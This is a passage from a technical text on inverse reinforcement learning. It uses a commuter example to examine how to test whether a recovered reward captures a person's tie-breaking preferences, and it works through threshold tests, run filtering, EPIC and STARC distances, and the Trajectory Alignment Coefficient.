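A preference that lowers the task reward by 1 passes on 87% of runs in the noisiest environment but on about one run in 2,500 in the least noisy. The threshold $\delta$ therefore measures how random the environment is, not how much task reward a preference may give up. Tripathi's bound is strict only where there is little noise, although she calls it "very strict" and hopes to relax it. In the noisiest environment, someone who gives up 30% of the task's value still passes on more than half of their runs.

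A rule for partial overlap wouldn't fix this. Suppose the analyst accepts any policy that passes on at least 80% of its runs. By the formula, the preference can then reduce the task reward by at most $0.80\,\sigma$, which is 1.6 in the noisiest environment and 0.16 in the calmest.

The simulator in the highway experiment is deterministic, so Tripathi added random disturbances to the vehicles' speed and angular acceleration. Larger disturbances would probably have widened the range of the optimal policy's returns and lowered the threshold, so a driving style might have passed because of the size of the disturbances she chose.

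Without randomness, every run of the optimal policy earns the same return, and $\delta$ equals that return, so only exact ties pass. On the original commute, $\delta$ is 10. Taking route B earns 10 and passes, but it would fail if the detour lowered the return to 9.7, however little the commuter minded. Requiring exact ties conflicts with the thesis's own account of preference, which includes options that a person merely perceives as equal. The grid player who missed the bonus would also fail in a deterministic version of the game, because the optimal policy would earn more every time.

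Even exact ties can be a problem when the options differ in spread. Suppose both routes average 10, but the standard deviation is 2 for A and 4 for B. Measured against route A, a commuter who always takes B gives up nothing on average but passes on only 79% of mornings. Someone who gives up 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, passes on 87%.

The comparison also depends on which optimal policy the analyst uses. Routes A and B are both optimal here, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm may break the tie arbitrarily. The threshold is 6.71 if the algorithm settles on A but only 3.42 if it settles on B. With the lower threshold, the person who gives up 1 on average now passes on 99.7% of runs.

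### What filtering does to the preference

When returns overlap only partly, Tripathi discards the runs below the threshold and learns from the rest. This can change the preference in the data as well as removing failures. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses the general technique of imitating only successful runs. By Bayes' rule, the share of each option among the surviving runs is proportional to how often the participant chose it multiplied by how often it passed. For the commuter,

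$$\frac{P(\text{B} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{A} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{B})}{P(\text{A})} \times \frac{q_B}{q_A},$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the routes' pass rates. If the rates are equal, filtering leaves the nine-to-one split as it was. This is good news for exact ties with the same spread.

Now suppose the detour to B lowers the task reward by 1. With a standard deviation of 2, A passes 95% of the time and B 87%, so B's share of the runs that pass is 89%, close to 90%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the commuter still takes B on 900 of 1,000 mornings, but on average fewer than one of those runs passes, compared with about 95 of the 100 trips by A. B's share falls to 0.4%, and a Boltzmann fit with $\beta = 1$ would put the value of quiet at −5.6 instead of 2.2. The analyst would conclude that the commuter strongly dislikes quiet, when in fact the commuter happily accepts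 a detour for it.

The discarded trips were also the most informative. A commuter who keeps taking B when it costs 1 extra has shown that the preference is worth at least about that much to them. Tripathi herself criticises earlier methods for throwing away failed demonstrations, which she says carry important information.

Another weakness of filtering single runs is that a run can pass by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and two gambles, one of which sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. If the data contain each action equally often, a third of the runs that earned 1 come from this gamble. A policy that imitates those runs still chooses the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, no matter how much data it is trained on.

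The level crossing on route B works the same way. Suppose it closes on 30% of mornings, which makes a commuter on route B miss work, while route A always earns 10. The commuter takes B 90% of the time and so misses work on 27% of mornings. The filter removes every run on which the commuter met a closed crossing but keeps the rest, so B still makes up 86% of the remaining runs. A program that imitates those runs would make the commuter miss work on 26% of mornings. An analyst who also estimated the transition probabilities from them would conclude that the crossing never closes.

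Russo proves that exact imitation of successful runs can't lower the success rate. Here the rate rises from 73% to 74%, which is consistent with the theorem but is a poor measure of safety. The guarantee covers the chance of passing the threshold, not the average return. If the analyst sets the threshold too high, the method can favour options that usually do badly but occasionally do very well. In Russo's example, 99 options have widely scattered rewards that average 0.5, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds favour the reliable option, while very high ones favour the volatile options and lower the average reward.

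Paster and colleagues suggest a remedy called ESPER, which groups runs by the agent's actions, ignoring chance outcomes, and labels each run with its group's average return. On the commute, every trip by B would be labelled 7.3, even when the crossing was open, so a threshold of 9 would remove them all. In the gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, compared with −0.02 for a method that used each run's own return. Tripathi's procedure could likewise accept or reject options by their average return. The new grid policy did avoid the path around the bomb, but the crossing example suggests that filtering runs by their individual returns won't always have this effect.

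### Other ways to set the limit

The most direct alternative is to state how much return a policy may give up to satisfy a preference. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who will accept a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest. With such a limit, noise no longer affects how large a loss is acceptable, only how many runs the analyst needs. If each policy's returns have a standard deviation of 2, running each policy 1,000 times estimates the difference between their average returns to within about 0.18, with 95% confidence.

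Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, build a budget into the plan itself. Their setting is medical advice, where several treatments may be almost equally good and a doctor may want to choose by side effects or expense. The system offers a set of actions in each state, and the user can pick any of them. Whatever the user picks, the expected return from every state must satisfy

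$$V(s) \ge (1 - \varepsilon)\,V^*(s),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best possible value and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction the user may lose. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the commuter may choose anything that earns at least 9.5 from home. The detour to B, at 9.7, is allowed, and the park, at 9, isn't.

Preferences at different decisions share the same limit on lost return. Suppose the walk from either shop to work also has a scenic version, which lowers the return by 0.3 measured from the shop and so by 0.27 measured from home. The detour alone leaves a return of 9.7 from home and the scenic walk alone leaves 9.73, but together they leave 9.43, which is too low. The system can't allow both, so someone has to decide which preference matters more. Milani Fard and Pineau look for the policy that offers the most options in total, but their exact methods become slow beyond a few hundred state-action pairs.

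The worst-case requirement affects which routes are allowed. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* improves a second objective while keeping the first within a tolerance of its best value. The tolerance there is a technical device that shrinks during training, but an analyst could fix it at, say, 0.5. A program that maximised quiet could then take route B on half of mornings and the even quieter park on the other half, since this averages 9.5. Milani Fard and Pineau's rule would exclude the park, because a user who always chose it would average 9.

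A budget reflects how much task reward the person responsible for the task is willing to lose, which may be less than the participant would give up. A commuter who values quiet at 2 would accept a detour that reduces the task reward by 1, but a budget of 0.5 rules it out. This is a reason to record the preference separately from the decision whether to follow it.

Tripathi proposes limits on individual features as a future improvement. A total return allows a good result in one respect to make up for a bad one in another. On the highway, for example, a driver might follow other cars too closely but make up for it by changing lanes less often. A minimum following distance would catch this. Limits would also let an analyst accept the good parts of a run and reject the rest, which a threshold on the total return doesn't allow. But someone has to choose each limit, and a badly chosen one could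 forbid the preference itself. A limit on distance walked, for example, would rule out the longer route to the quiet shop even if the commuter had plenty of time.

The limits can also come from the participant. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, start from Herbert Simon's theory that people faced with hard decisions often look for something good enough and not for the best. They describe each run by a list of costs, such as travel time and noise. A new run is certain to be acceptable to the participant if it is no worse than their demonstration on any of the costs, whatever importance they attach to each. To measure how far a run $\xi$ is from this, with some margin to spare, Shah and colleagues use its subdominance to a demonstration $\tilde{\xi}$:

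$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \alpha_k\,(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde{\xi})) + 1\big),$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$-th cost and $\alpha_k$ is a positive number that sets the size of the margin.

Suppose the commuter's trip by B took 22 minutes at a noise level of 40, and let both $\alpha_k$ be 1. Route A takes 20 minutes at a noise level of 70. It scores 0 for time and $70 - 40 + 1 = 31$ for noise, so the method can't guarantee that the commuter would accept it. A new route that takes 21 minutes at a noise level of 39 scores 0 on both, so the guarantee holds. A rule based on travel time alone would have accepted route A. The acceptability rule accounts for the commuter's preference for quiet only because noise is on the list of costs.

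The experiments show how far acceptability and task return can diverge. The table gives results for a simulated lunar lander, with demonstrations from a deliberately imperfect program. Relative acceptability is how often a method's runs are guaranteed to be acceptable, divided by how often one demonstration would be acceptable by the standard of another. GAIL trains a policy to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator, and MinSubFI is the method Shah and colleagues propose.

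| Method | Average task return | Relative acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 113 | 1 |
| GAIL | 256 | 0.00 |
| MinSubFI, given features | 268 | 1.03 |
| MinSubFI, learned features | −269 | 2.24 |

GAIL more than doubled the demonstrations' return, but its runs were not guaranteed to be acceptable. The version of MinSubFI that learned its own features had the highest acceptability but a very poor return. An analyst who cares about both the task and the participant therefore needs to measure both return and acceptability.

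Shah and colleagues also collected lunar-lander demonstrations from non-expert human players, who scored 173 on average. One version of their method scored 193, while their other versions and all the rival methods scored lower than the players. The researchers calculated acceptability from the cost features instead of asking the players for their opinion. They left testing in settings where acceptability is subjective for future work.

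### What a pass establishes

Suppose three algorithms learn from the original commute. The first assigns quiet a value of 2.2, the second assigns it 0, and the third gets the sign wrong and assigns it −2.2. The first takes route B every morning, the second takes either route, and the third always takes A. All three earn a task return of 10, so all three pass any test based on task return. Such tests become less informative about whether an algorithm has learned the commuter's preference as the routes get closer to a tie.

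Failing Tripathi's test is also inconclusive. A reward fitted only to trips by the two shop routes puts no weight on coffee, because every trip includes it. If the city then opens the park route, and the park is quieter than either shop, the learned policy will go through the park and earn 9. In a deterministic task this fails the test, although the commuter has never chosen quiet over coffee. The policy fails because the demonstrations could not show how the commuter weighs coffee against quiet.

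Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that when a policy trained on a learned reward does badly, the score doesn't show whether the reward is wrong or the training failed. When the policy does well, that is evidence about the reward only in the test environment. *STARC* (2023) makes the same point about training failures and adds that the test is resource-intensive. Both papers recommend comparing reward functions directly. This is possible in simulations, where the researcher knows the demonstrator's reward, but not with real participants.

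A good score may not even show that the learned reward can train another policy to behave well. Researchers often train the policy and the reward together. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward that seemed to work well during joint training could fail to train a new policy from scratch. Tripathi's third step does learn a policy after recovering the reward, and repeating that step from several random starting points would make the check more reliable.

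A rising task score can conceal a faulty reward. *CriticHack* (2026) studied rewards that a model assigns from images of a robot at work. The reward model could tell successes from failures, and the robot's success rate rose during training, but the robot also acted on the wrong object more often. Handling the wrong object looks like progress, so it scored higher than failures in which the robot achieved little. The paper recommends checking how the reward model scores the policy's own failures before any training. The equivalent check for the commuter is to look at the values $\hat{R}$ gives routes A and B before running a policy.

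Passing Tripathi's test is evidence that the learned behaviour is compatible with the task, by a standard that depends on how noisy the environment is. The score doesn't use the participant's own reward, $R_H$, so passing isn't evidence that $\hat{R}$ represents the participant.

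## Checking the recovered reward against the participant's own reward

A program that reliably gets the commuter to work with a coffee may still rank coffee shops in the opposite order from the commuter. To find out, an analyst has to compare the recovered reward, $\hat{R}$, with the participant's reward, $R_H$. Nobody observes $R_H$, so the analyst needs a reference to use in its place.

### Four references for a hidden reward

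The recovered reward is easiest to check when the participant is simulated. The researcher writes a reward function, a program uses it to make choices, and the IRL algorithm receives only those choices. The researcher can then compare the recovered reward directly with the original. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulate agents that give different weights to several human values. In one setting, the agents choose routes on a road network inspired by Shanghai's, where correlations between the values make the weights harder to learn. The commuter's weights would be harder to learn for the same reason if the quiet shop is also the sunny one.

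If an algorithm can't recover a preference from a simulated commuter who chooses exactly as the algorithm assumes, it is unlikely to recover one from a real commuter. Success shows only that the method works for people who choose that way. Since a slightly wrong behavioural model can produce a very wrong reward, the researcher should also simulate commuters who don't choose as the model assumes.

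A second option is to assign a reward to a real person, as the CRED study did. For example, participants could play on behalf of a fictional commuter who earns 10 points by either route and 1 more for a quiet trip, while the algorithm receives a task reward that gives 10 points for either route. The demonstrations would then include real slips and difficulties with the controls. This can show that a method recovers a preference people act on, but not that it recovers their own preferences.

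Participants can also try to write down $R_H$ themselves, but reward functions are hard to write. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, even experts typically design them by ad hoc trial and error. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked practitioners with advanced degrees to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The five in the control group adjusted their weights about 50 times on average. Agents trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the target pad in only 20% of runs, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five participants, those figures are possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did.

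A commuter who writes "quiet: 3" may therefore not realise that this means being willing to give up as much as 3 units of task reward for a quiet trip. The analyst can check by asking the commuter about such trades. Without that check, a written reward is better evidence of which option someone prefers than of how strongly they prefer it.

The last option is to set aside some of the participant's choices before fitting, then see whether $\hat{R}$ predicts them. These choices reflect the person's own preference without requiring them to describe it. However, predicting the choices correctly doesn't show the motive behind them, because a commuter who takes route B out of habit is as predictable as one who takes it for the quiet.

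### A study with assigned and self-written rewards

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used an assigned reward in one task and a self-written one in another. They wanted a robot to work out for itself when it had seen enough demonstrations. Their criterion is regret, the return lost under the participant's reward by following the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ instead of the best one, $\pi^*$. They divide it by the loss from acting at random:

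$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{J_H(\pi^*) - J_H(\hat{\pi})}{J_H(\pi^*) - J_H(\pi_{\text{random}})},$$

where $J_H$ is expected return under $R_H$. A value of 0 means that the learned policy is as good as the best, and 1 means that it is no better than random.

The robot doesn't know $R_H$, so it can only estimate a limit on its regret. After each demonstration, it repeats four steps.

1. Use Bayesian IRL to draw many reward functions that are plausible given the demonstrations.
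2. Find the policy that is optimal for the most probable reward function.
3. Calculate that policy's normalised regret under each of the sampled functions.
4. Sort the results and find a value that, with 95% confidence, is at least as high as the 95th percentile of regret. Stop asking for demonstrations if this value is below a chosen limit.

Trinh and colleagues recruited 11 people on a university campus, who taught a simulated agent through an online interface. In a grid task, participants received a randomly generated reward function, with a colour for each feature. In a driving task, they wrote their own by weighting three lanes, collisions and dirt patches. The instructions gave example weights of 1, 2, 3, −10 and −5 for someone who likes to keep right and avoid accidents. Participants demonstrated one action at a time until the agent had enough demonstrations, then rated from 1 to 5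 how well its policy matched what they intended.

Each participant did both tasks under three stopping rules, without knowing which was in use. The regret rule had a limit of 0.3. The second stopped once the learned policy had stayed the same for three demonstrations in a row. The third set aside every fifth demonstration and stopped once the policy reproduced them all.

| Stopping rule | States demonstrated, grid | States demonstrated, driving | Rating, grid | Rating, driving |
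|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret limit | 22% | 25% | 4.31 | 4.15 |
| Unchanged policy | 45% | 69% | 3.47 | 3.00 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 64% | 60% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations in both tasks. It also received the highest ratings, but the differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

On average, 14% of the demonstrations in the grid task were suboptimal under the assigned reward, and 8% of those in the driving task were suboptimal under the reward the participant had written. Trinh and colleagues conclude that people don't perfectly follow even their own reward function. But some of the 8% may instead reflect preferences missing from the written reward, because five weights can't express everything a driver cares about. For example, someone who prefers to pass other cars on the left would seem to be making mistakes. This matters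 for tie-breaking because people are likely to leave out the small preferences that the analyst hopes to find.

The errors had little effect on the stopping rule itself. In simulations that deliberately included suboptimal demonstrations, its accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

### The tie agreement rate

The most direct test of a recovered tie-breaking preference is to measure the tie agreement rate, which is the share of held-out ties where the learned policy picks the same option as the participant.

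With two options, an uninformative policy agrees half the time. Suppose the learned policy agrees with the commuter at 16 ties out of 20. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is

$$\frac{4845 + 1140 + 190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} = 0.6\%,$$

where the numbers on top count the ways to agree 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 times. The policy has therefore almost certainly captured something about the commuter's choices. If the analyst runs the same test on 100 indifferent people, though, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them reaches 16.

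Chance is the right baseline only if no trivial rule does better. If the quiet shop is on the left in most of the held-out ties, "always go left" will score well too. The analyst should balance the layouts or compare the policy with the best such rule. A reward function learned from somebody else is another useful baseline. If most people like quiet, a stranger's reward may predict this commuter's choices just as well, in which case the algorithm has learned only a common taste.

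The ceiling is usually below 100% because people don't always repeat their choices. Suppose the commuter chooses the quiet route at each tie with probability $q$. If they face the same tie twice, the probability that they choose the same way is

$$r = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

With $q = 0.9$, this repeat consistency is 82%. A policy that chooses quiet 90% of the time, as the commuter does, would also agree with them 82% of the time. But a policy that always chooses quiet would agree 90% of the time, which is the most any policy could achieve. An analyst who has measured $r$ can find this limit from

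$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2r - 1}}{2}.$$

If the commuter is surer about some ties than others, the limit lies between the average repeat consistency (82%) and the value from the formula (90%).

A repeat consistency near 50% means that the participant has no stable leaning. The floor and the ceiling are then the same, so a low agreement rate is not evidence against the algorithm. Measuring consistency first can save the analyst from fitting a reward unnecessarily. Participants who repeat their choices from memory would raise the apparent ceiling, so precautions such as redrawing the streets matter here too.

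Twenty ties are enough to detect a strong preference but not to measure performance precisely. For 16 agreements out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%, so the policy might be barely better than chance or as good as possible. For 80 out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%, which rules out a score of 90%. Weak preferences are also easy to miss. With 20 ties, a policy needs at least 15 agreements before the probability of doing that well by chance falls below 5%. If the commuter chooses quiet only 62% of the time, even a policy that has the preference exactly right will reach 15 only about one time in six.

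The recovered reward can score high in familiar layouts whether it favors quiet or favors shop B, so some of the held-out ties should come from new layouts.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

When the researcher knows $R_H$, because a simulated participant acts on it, they can compare it with $\hat{R}$ number by number. A useful distance between the two has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. Skalse and Abate explain why the square root of the summed squared differences in reward is therefore misleading. Doubling every reward changes no decision but can produce a large distance. And if every reward is tiny, a function and its exact opposite are close together.

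Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions without training a policy. The first step replaces each function $R$ with a standardised version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. The formula adds the average reward for leaving $s'$, discounted by one step, and subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$. The last term is the same for every transition.

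This removes potential shaping. Suppose shaping gives shop B a potential of $x$. Every step into the shop gains $\gamma x$, but every step out of it loses $x$, so the discounted average reward for leaving the shop falls by $\gamma x$, which cancels the gain. The remaining changes cancel in the same way.

The second step draws many transitions and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised functions. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling all the rewards makes no difference. The last step turns the correlation into a distance:

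$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Gleave and colleagues found that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in environments that were not used to learn the reward. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated reward functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC doesn't use the transition function, which is convenient when nobody knows how the environment works. But its averages therefore include transitions that can't happen, such as taking route B and arriving at shop A. Two reward functions that differ only in their value for that transition lead to the same behaviour on the commute, yet EPIC can assign them a large distance.

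*STARC* (short for standardised reward comparison) introduced a family of distances that do use the transition function. Calculating one takes three steps, and the first again standardises each reward function. One simple way is to pick any policy $\pi$, calculate the value $V^\pi(s)$ of following it from each state, and set

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

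with the average taken over outcomes that actually follow the action. This removes both potential shaping and redistribution over successor states. Take two commuters from earlier, one who likes shop B and one who likes the walk from it, and let $\pi$ choose each route half the time.

| Step | Likes shop B | Likes the walk from B | Both, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to shop A | 1 | 1 | −1.10 |
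| Home to shop B | 3.20 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Shop A to work | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Shop B to work | 10 | 12.44 | 0 |

The two functions become identical, as they should, because no choice on this commute could tell the commuters apart.

The second step divides the standardised function by its overall size, which here turns −1.10 and 1.10 into −0.71 and 0.71. The third step measures the distance between the results. Skalse and Abate use half the straight-line distance, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. They also standardise slightly differently, choosing the smallest of the equivalent reward functions.

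The main advantage of these distances is a guarantee about regret. If $\hat{R}$ ranks a policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_H(\pi_1) - J_H(\pi_2) \le U \times \big(\max_\pi J_H(\pi) - \min_\pi J_H(\pi)\big) \times d(R_H, \hat{R}),$$

where $U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the reward functions. *STARC* also proves a bound in the other direction: for any two reward functions, some pair of policies has a regret of at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret.

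EPIC has a weaker guarantee, which uses the size of the reward function instead of the range of returns. Potential shaping can make a reward function as large as you like without changing any difference between returns, so the bound may be too loose to be useful.

*STARC* also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.86 for one of the new distances and 0.78 for EPIC. The distance was harder to measure in a test with a simulated robot arm, because the states were continuous and the researchers had to estimate it from samples. They got 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, for two reward functions whose true distance is 0. They suspect that the method accumulates noise and counts it as a difference between the reward functions. The estimates still put four altered reward functions in the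 expected order, from equivalent to opposite, but errors of that size would hide a tie-breaking preference.

### A small distance with the tie-break reversed

Suppose the commuter makes one choice each morning between route A, route B and the park. The task reward is 1, 1 and 0 respectively, and the quiet on route B is worth an extra 0.1 to the commuter, so $R_H$ is 1, 1.1 and 0. If an algorithm recovers 1.1, 1 and 0, it reverses the tie-break, and the optimal policy for the recovered reward takes route A every morning even though the commuter prefers route B.

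To find the STARC distance, subtract the average, 0.7, from each function. This gives

$$(0.3,\ 0.4,\ -0.7) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.4,\ 0.3,\ -0.7).$$

Both have length $\sqrt{0.74} = 0.860$, and they are $\sqrt{0.02} = 0.141$ apart. The distance is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.141}{0.860} = 0.08.$$

EPIC also gives 0.08 if the researcher samples only these three options, equally often. Most people would consider 0.08 a success on a scale that runs to 1. The table compares this result with two others the algorithm might have produced.

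| Recovered values (A, B, park) | STARC distance | Learned policy picks | Its regret | Worst regret for any pair of policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1, 0 | 0.08 | A | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.04 | Either | 0 to 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.22 | B | 0 | 0.45 |

The second function has the smallest distance even though it contains no preference at all, and the third has the largest even though it is the only one with the right tie-break. The distance isn't at fault, since it closely follows the worst regret. The third function greatly exaggerates the value of quiet. It rates a half-and-half mixture of route B and the park as highly as route A, although the commuter values the mixture at 0.55 and route A at 1. But that mixture doesn't matter to someone who wants to know which shop the commuter prefers.

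The reversal does not matter very much when measured by regret. Each morning the commuter loses 0.1, the value of the preference $p$, out of a possible 1.1. Tie-breaking preferences are often worth little compared with the task, so getting one wrong will usually cause little regret. If the purpose is to get people to work by an acceptable route, the analyst can reasonably accept the error.

It matters a great deal if the analyst claims to know what the commuter likes. The claim is false, and a planner that relies on it serves the commuter worse than choosing between the shops at random, which would lose only 0.05 a morning. The commuter would also notice being sent to the loud shop every day.

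Trinh and colleagues' regret limit wouldn't catch the mistake either. Random choice among the three options is worth 0.7, so the normalised regret of always picking A is $0.1/(1.1 - 0.7) = 0.25$, within the 0.3 limit they used with participants.

A simple remedy is to repeat the calculation with only the tied options. Without the park, the standardised functions are (−0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, −0.05), and their STARC distance is 1, the maximum. The normalised regret rises to $0.1/(1.1 - 1.05) = 2$, twice the loss from acting at random. With only two options, the distance reflects the direction of the preference but not its strength, which needs a separate check. The distance is 0 if the recovered reward is higher for the right option by any amount, 1 if it is higher for the wrong one and 0.5 if it is equal for both.

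### Comparing rankings of trips

EPIC and STARC need a known $R_H$, so researchers can't calculate them for a real commuter's own preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use people's comparisons instead. A person says which of two trips they prefer, for many pairs of trips, and the researcher checks whether the reward function ranks each pair the same way. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient summarises the result. It adapts Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

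$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the person. The coefficient excludes pairs that tie for both. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

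Suppose the commuter compares 20 pairs of trips. In 16 of them, one trip has a higher task return, and the commuter prefers that trip and the recovered reward scores it higher. Each of the other four pairs contains a quiet trip and a loud one with the same task return.

| Recovered reward at the four ties | Commuter prefers quiet | Commuter says "equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Favours quiet | 1 | 0.89 |
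| Exactly equal | 0.89 | 1 |
| Favours loud | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The coefficient therefore falls further for a reversed preference than for a missing one, and it also falls for an invented preference. It can be too strict about exact ties, because fitted rewards almost never give two different trips exactly the same return. If the quiet trip's return is 0.001 higher, an indifferent commuter's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.89. To avoid this, the analyst can count returns within a small margin as equal, provided they choose the margin before looking at the results.

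Potential shaping doesn't affect the coefficient as long as all the trips start from the same place or the same distribution of places. This condition is necessary. In the earlier example that gave shop B a potential of 10, the return of a trip from home stayed at 10, but the return of a trip from shop B fell from 10 to 0.

Two studies, each with 11 practitioners, suggest that the coefficient helps people design rewards. In the 2025 study, practitioners chose between candidate reward functions for a small grid game. Access to the coefficient made them 41% more successful at picking functions that led to good policies, and 82% preferred having it. In the 2026 spacecraft study, the six people who saw the coefficient produced rewards with a landing rate of 63%, compared with 20% for the control group (p = 0.042). Neither study tested whether the coefficient can detect a preference between equally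 good options.

The 2026 study also introduced Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that an algorithm can maximise directly when fitting a reward. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, rewards fitted this way captured distinct driving styles better than rewards fitted with the usual loss. Soft-TAC's labels record only which of two trips is better, so they cannot represent an "equal" answer. After an algorithm has fitted a reward by maximising agreement on a set of comparisons, the analyst needs new comparisons to test that reward.

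In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use the coefficient to compare learned rewards with known ones in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving. They rank 500 trajectories, which make 124,750 pairs. With so many pairs, a tie-breaking preference barely affects the coefficient. If 100 of them were ties between a quiet trip and a loud one, and the recovered reward ranked all 100 backwards and every other pair correctly, the coefficient would still be 0.998.

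As with STARC, the answer is to calculate the coefficient for the tied pairs alone. If the person always picks one trip and the reward function never gives an exact tie, the coefficient equals twice the agreement rate minus 1. Agreement on 16 of 20 ties gives a coefficient of 0.6.

### Why a good fit doesn't settle behaviour

Held-out choices also have a weakness common to all test sets. *STARC* points out that such a test shows only that a reward is accurate on similar data. Optimising the reward then changes behaviour, which leads to situations where the reward may be wrong.

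Suppose one held-out trip in 1,000 goes through the park. The recovered values for the two shops, 1 and 1.1, are exactly right, but the algorithm had no data on the park and gave it 5 instead of 0. The average error over the 1,000 trips is 0.005, and the tie agreement rate between the shops is as high as it can be. But a policy that optimises this reward goes through the park every morning, which gives a regret of 1.1, the largest possible. Scoring the learned behaviour with the task reward and comparing the score with a risk threshold would reveal the problem, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

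McKinney and colleagues studied this kind of failure experimentally. Their algorithm learned a reward from comparisons of behaviour while training an agent, the sampler, on that same reward. They then froze the reward, trained a new agent, the relearner, on it from scratch, and scored the relearner by the true reward. A program that knew the true reward made all the comparisons, so they contained no human error.

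One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained, up to eight million steps, without changing the number of comparisons. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. Longer sampler training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. This is probably because a well-trained sampler seldom behaves poorly, so the comparisons contain little about poor behaviour. A new agent starts out behaving poorly, and the learned reward gives it bad guidance.

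A second experiment used a grid with two rooms joined by a doorway, where an agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers rarely left that room, so the comparisons hardly covered the outside room, and the neural network sometimes gave squares there a high reward for no good reason. Over 20 runs, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, each fitted to a different resampling of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' scores barely changed, so anyone checking only those scores would have missed the problem.

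McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and true rewards were simple, and that what helped there may not help at a larger scale. They also learned rewards from comparisons rather than demonstrations, and they cite one inverse reinforcement learning method for which new agents trained on the learned reward matched the expert. The 2026 *CriticHack* experiments later found a similar problem with a robot's reward model.

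Other recent work takes more care to cover poor behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fit their rewards to comparisons of imagined trajectories drawn from the whole range of each feature. They evaluate these rewards on 500 trajectories from different stages of an agent's training, so a reward that is accurate only for skilled behaviour should score badly. Their rewards agreed with the true ones at least as well as rewards learned from real trajectories did. This fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation, although the study wasn't designed to test it.

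Retraining is also a good test of a recovered tie-break. If quiet is worth 0.1 on a commute worth 10, a training method whose return estimates are off by 1% can produce a policy that chooses either shop. Several new policies trained on the same frozen reward would then break the ties differently.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that give the analyst the most control, because failing them makes the later results hard to interpret.

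1. Simulate a participant who chooses exactly as the behavioural model assumes, and calculate the STARC distance for the tied options alone. A large distance points to a programming error, missing features, too strong a penalty, or demonstrations that can't reveal the preference.
2. Simulate participants who break the model's assumptions, for example with a different discount factor or a tendency to repeat themselves. If the recovered preference changes direction, the conclusion depends on an assumption that the analyst needs to check in real participants.
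3. Assign a preference to real people and try to recover it. If the simulations went well and this fails, the likely causes are awkward controls, unclear instructions or human errors that the model leaves out.
4. Let each participant face some ties twice, now following their own wishes. A repeat consistency near 50% means that there is no stable leaning to recover.
5. Measure the tie agreement rate on held-out ties in familiar layouts. If it is near chance although the participant is consistent, the features probably don't capture what the participant is responding to.
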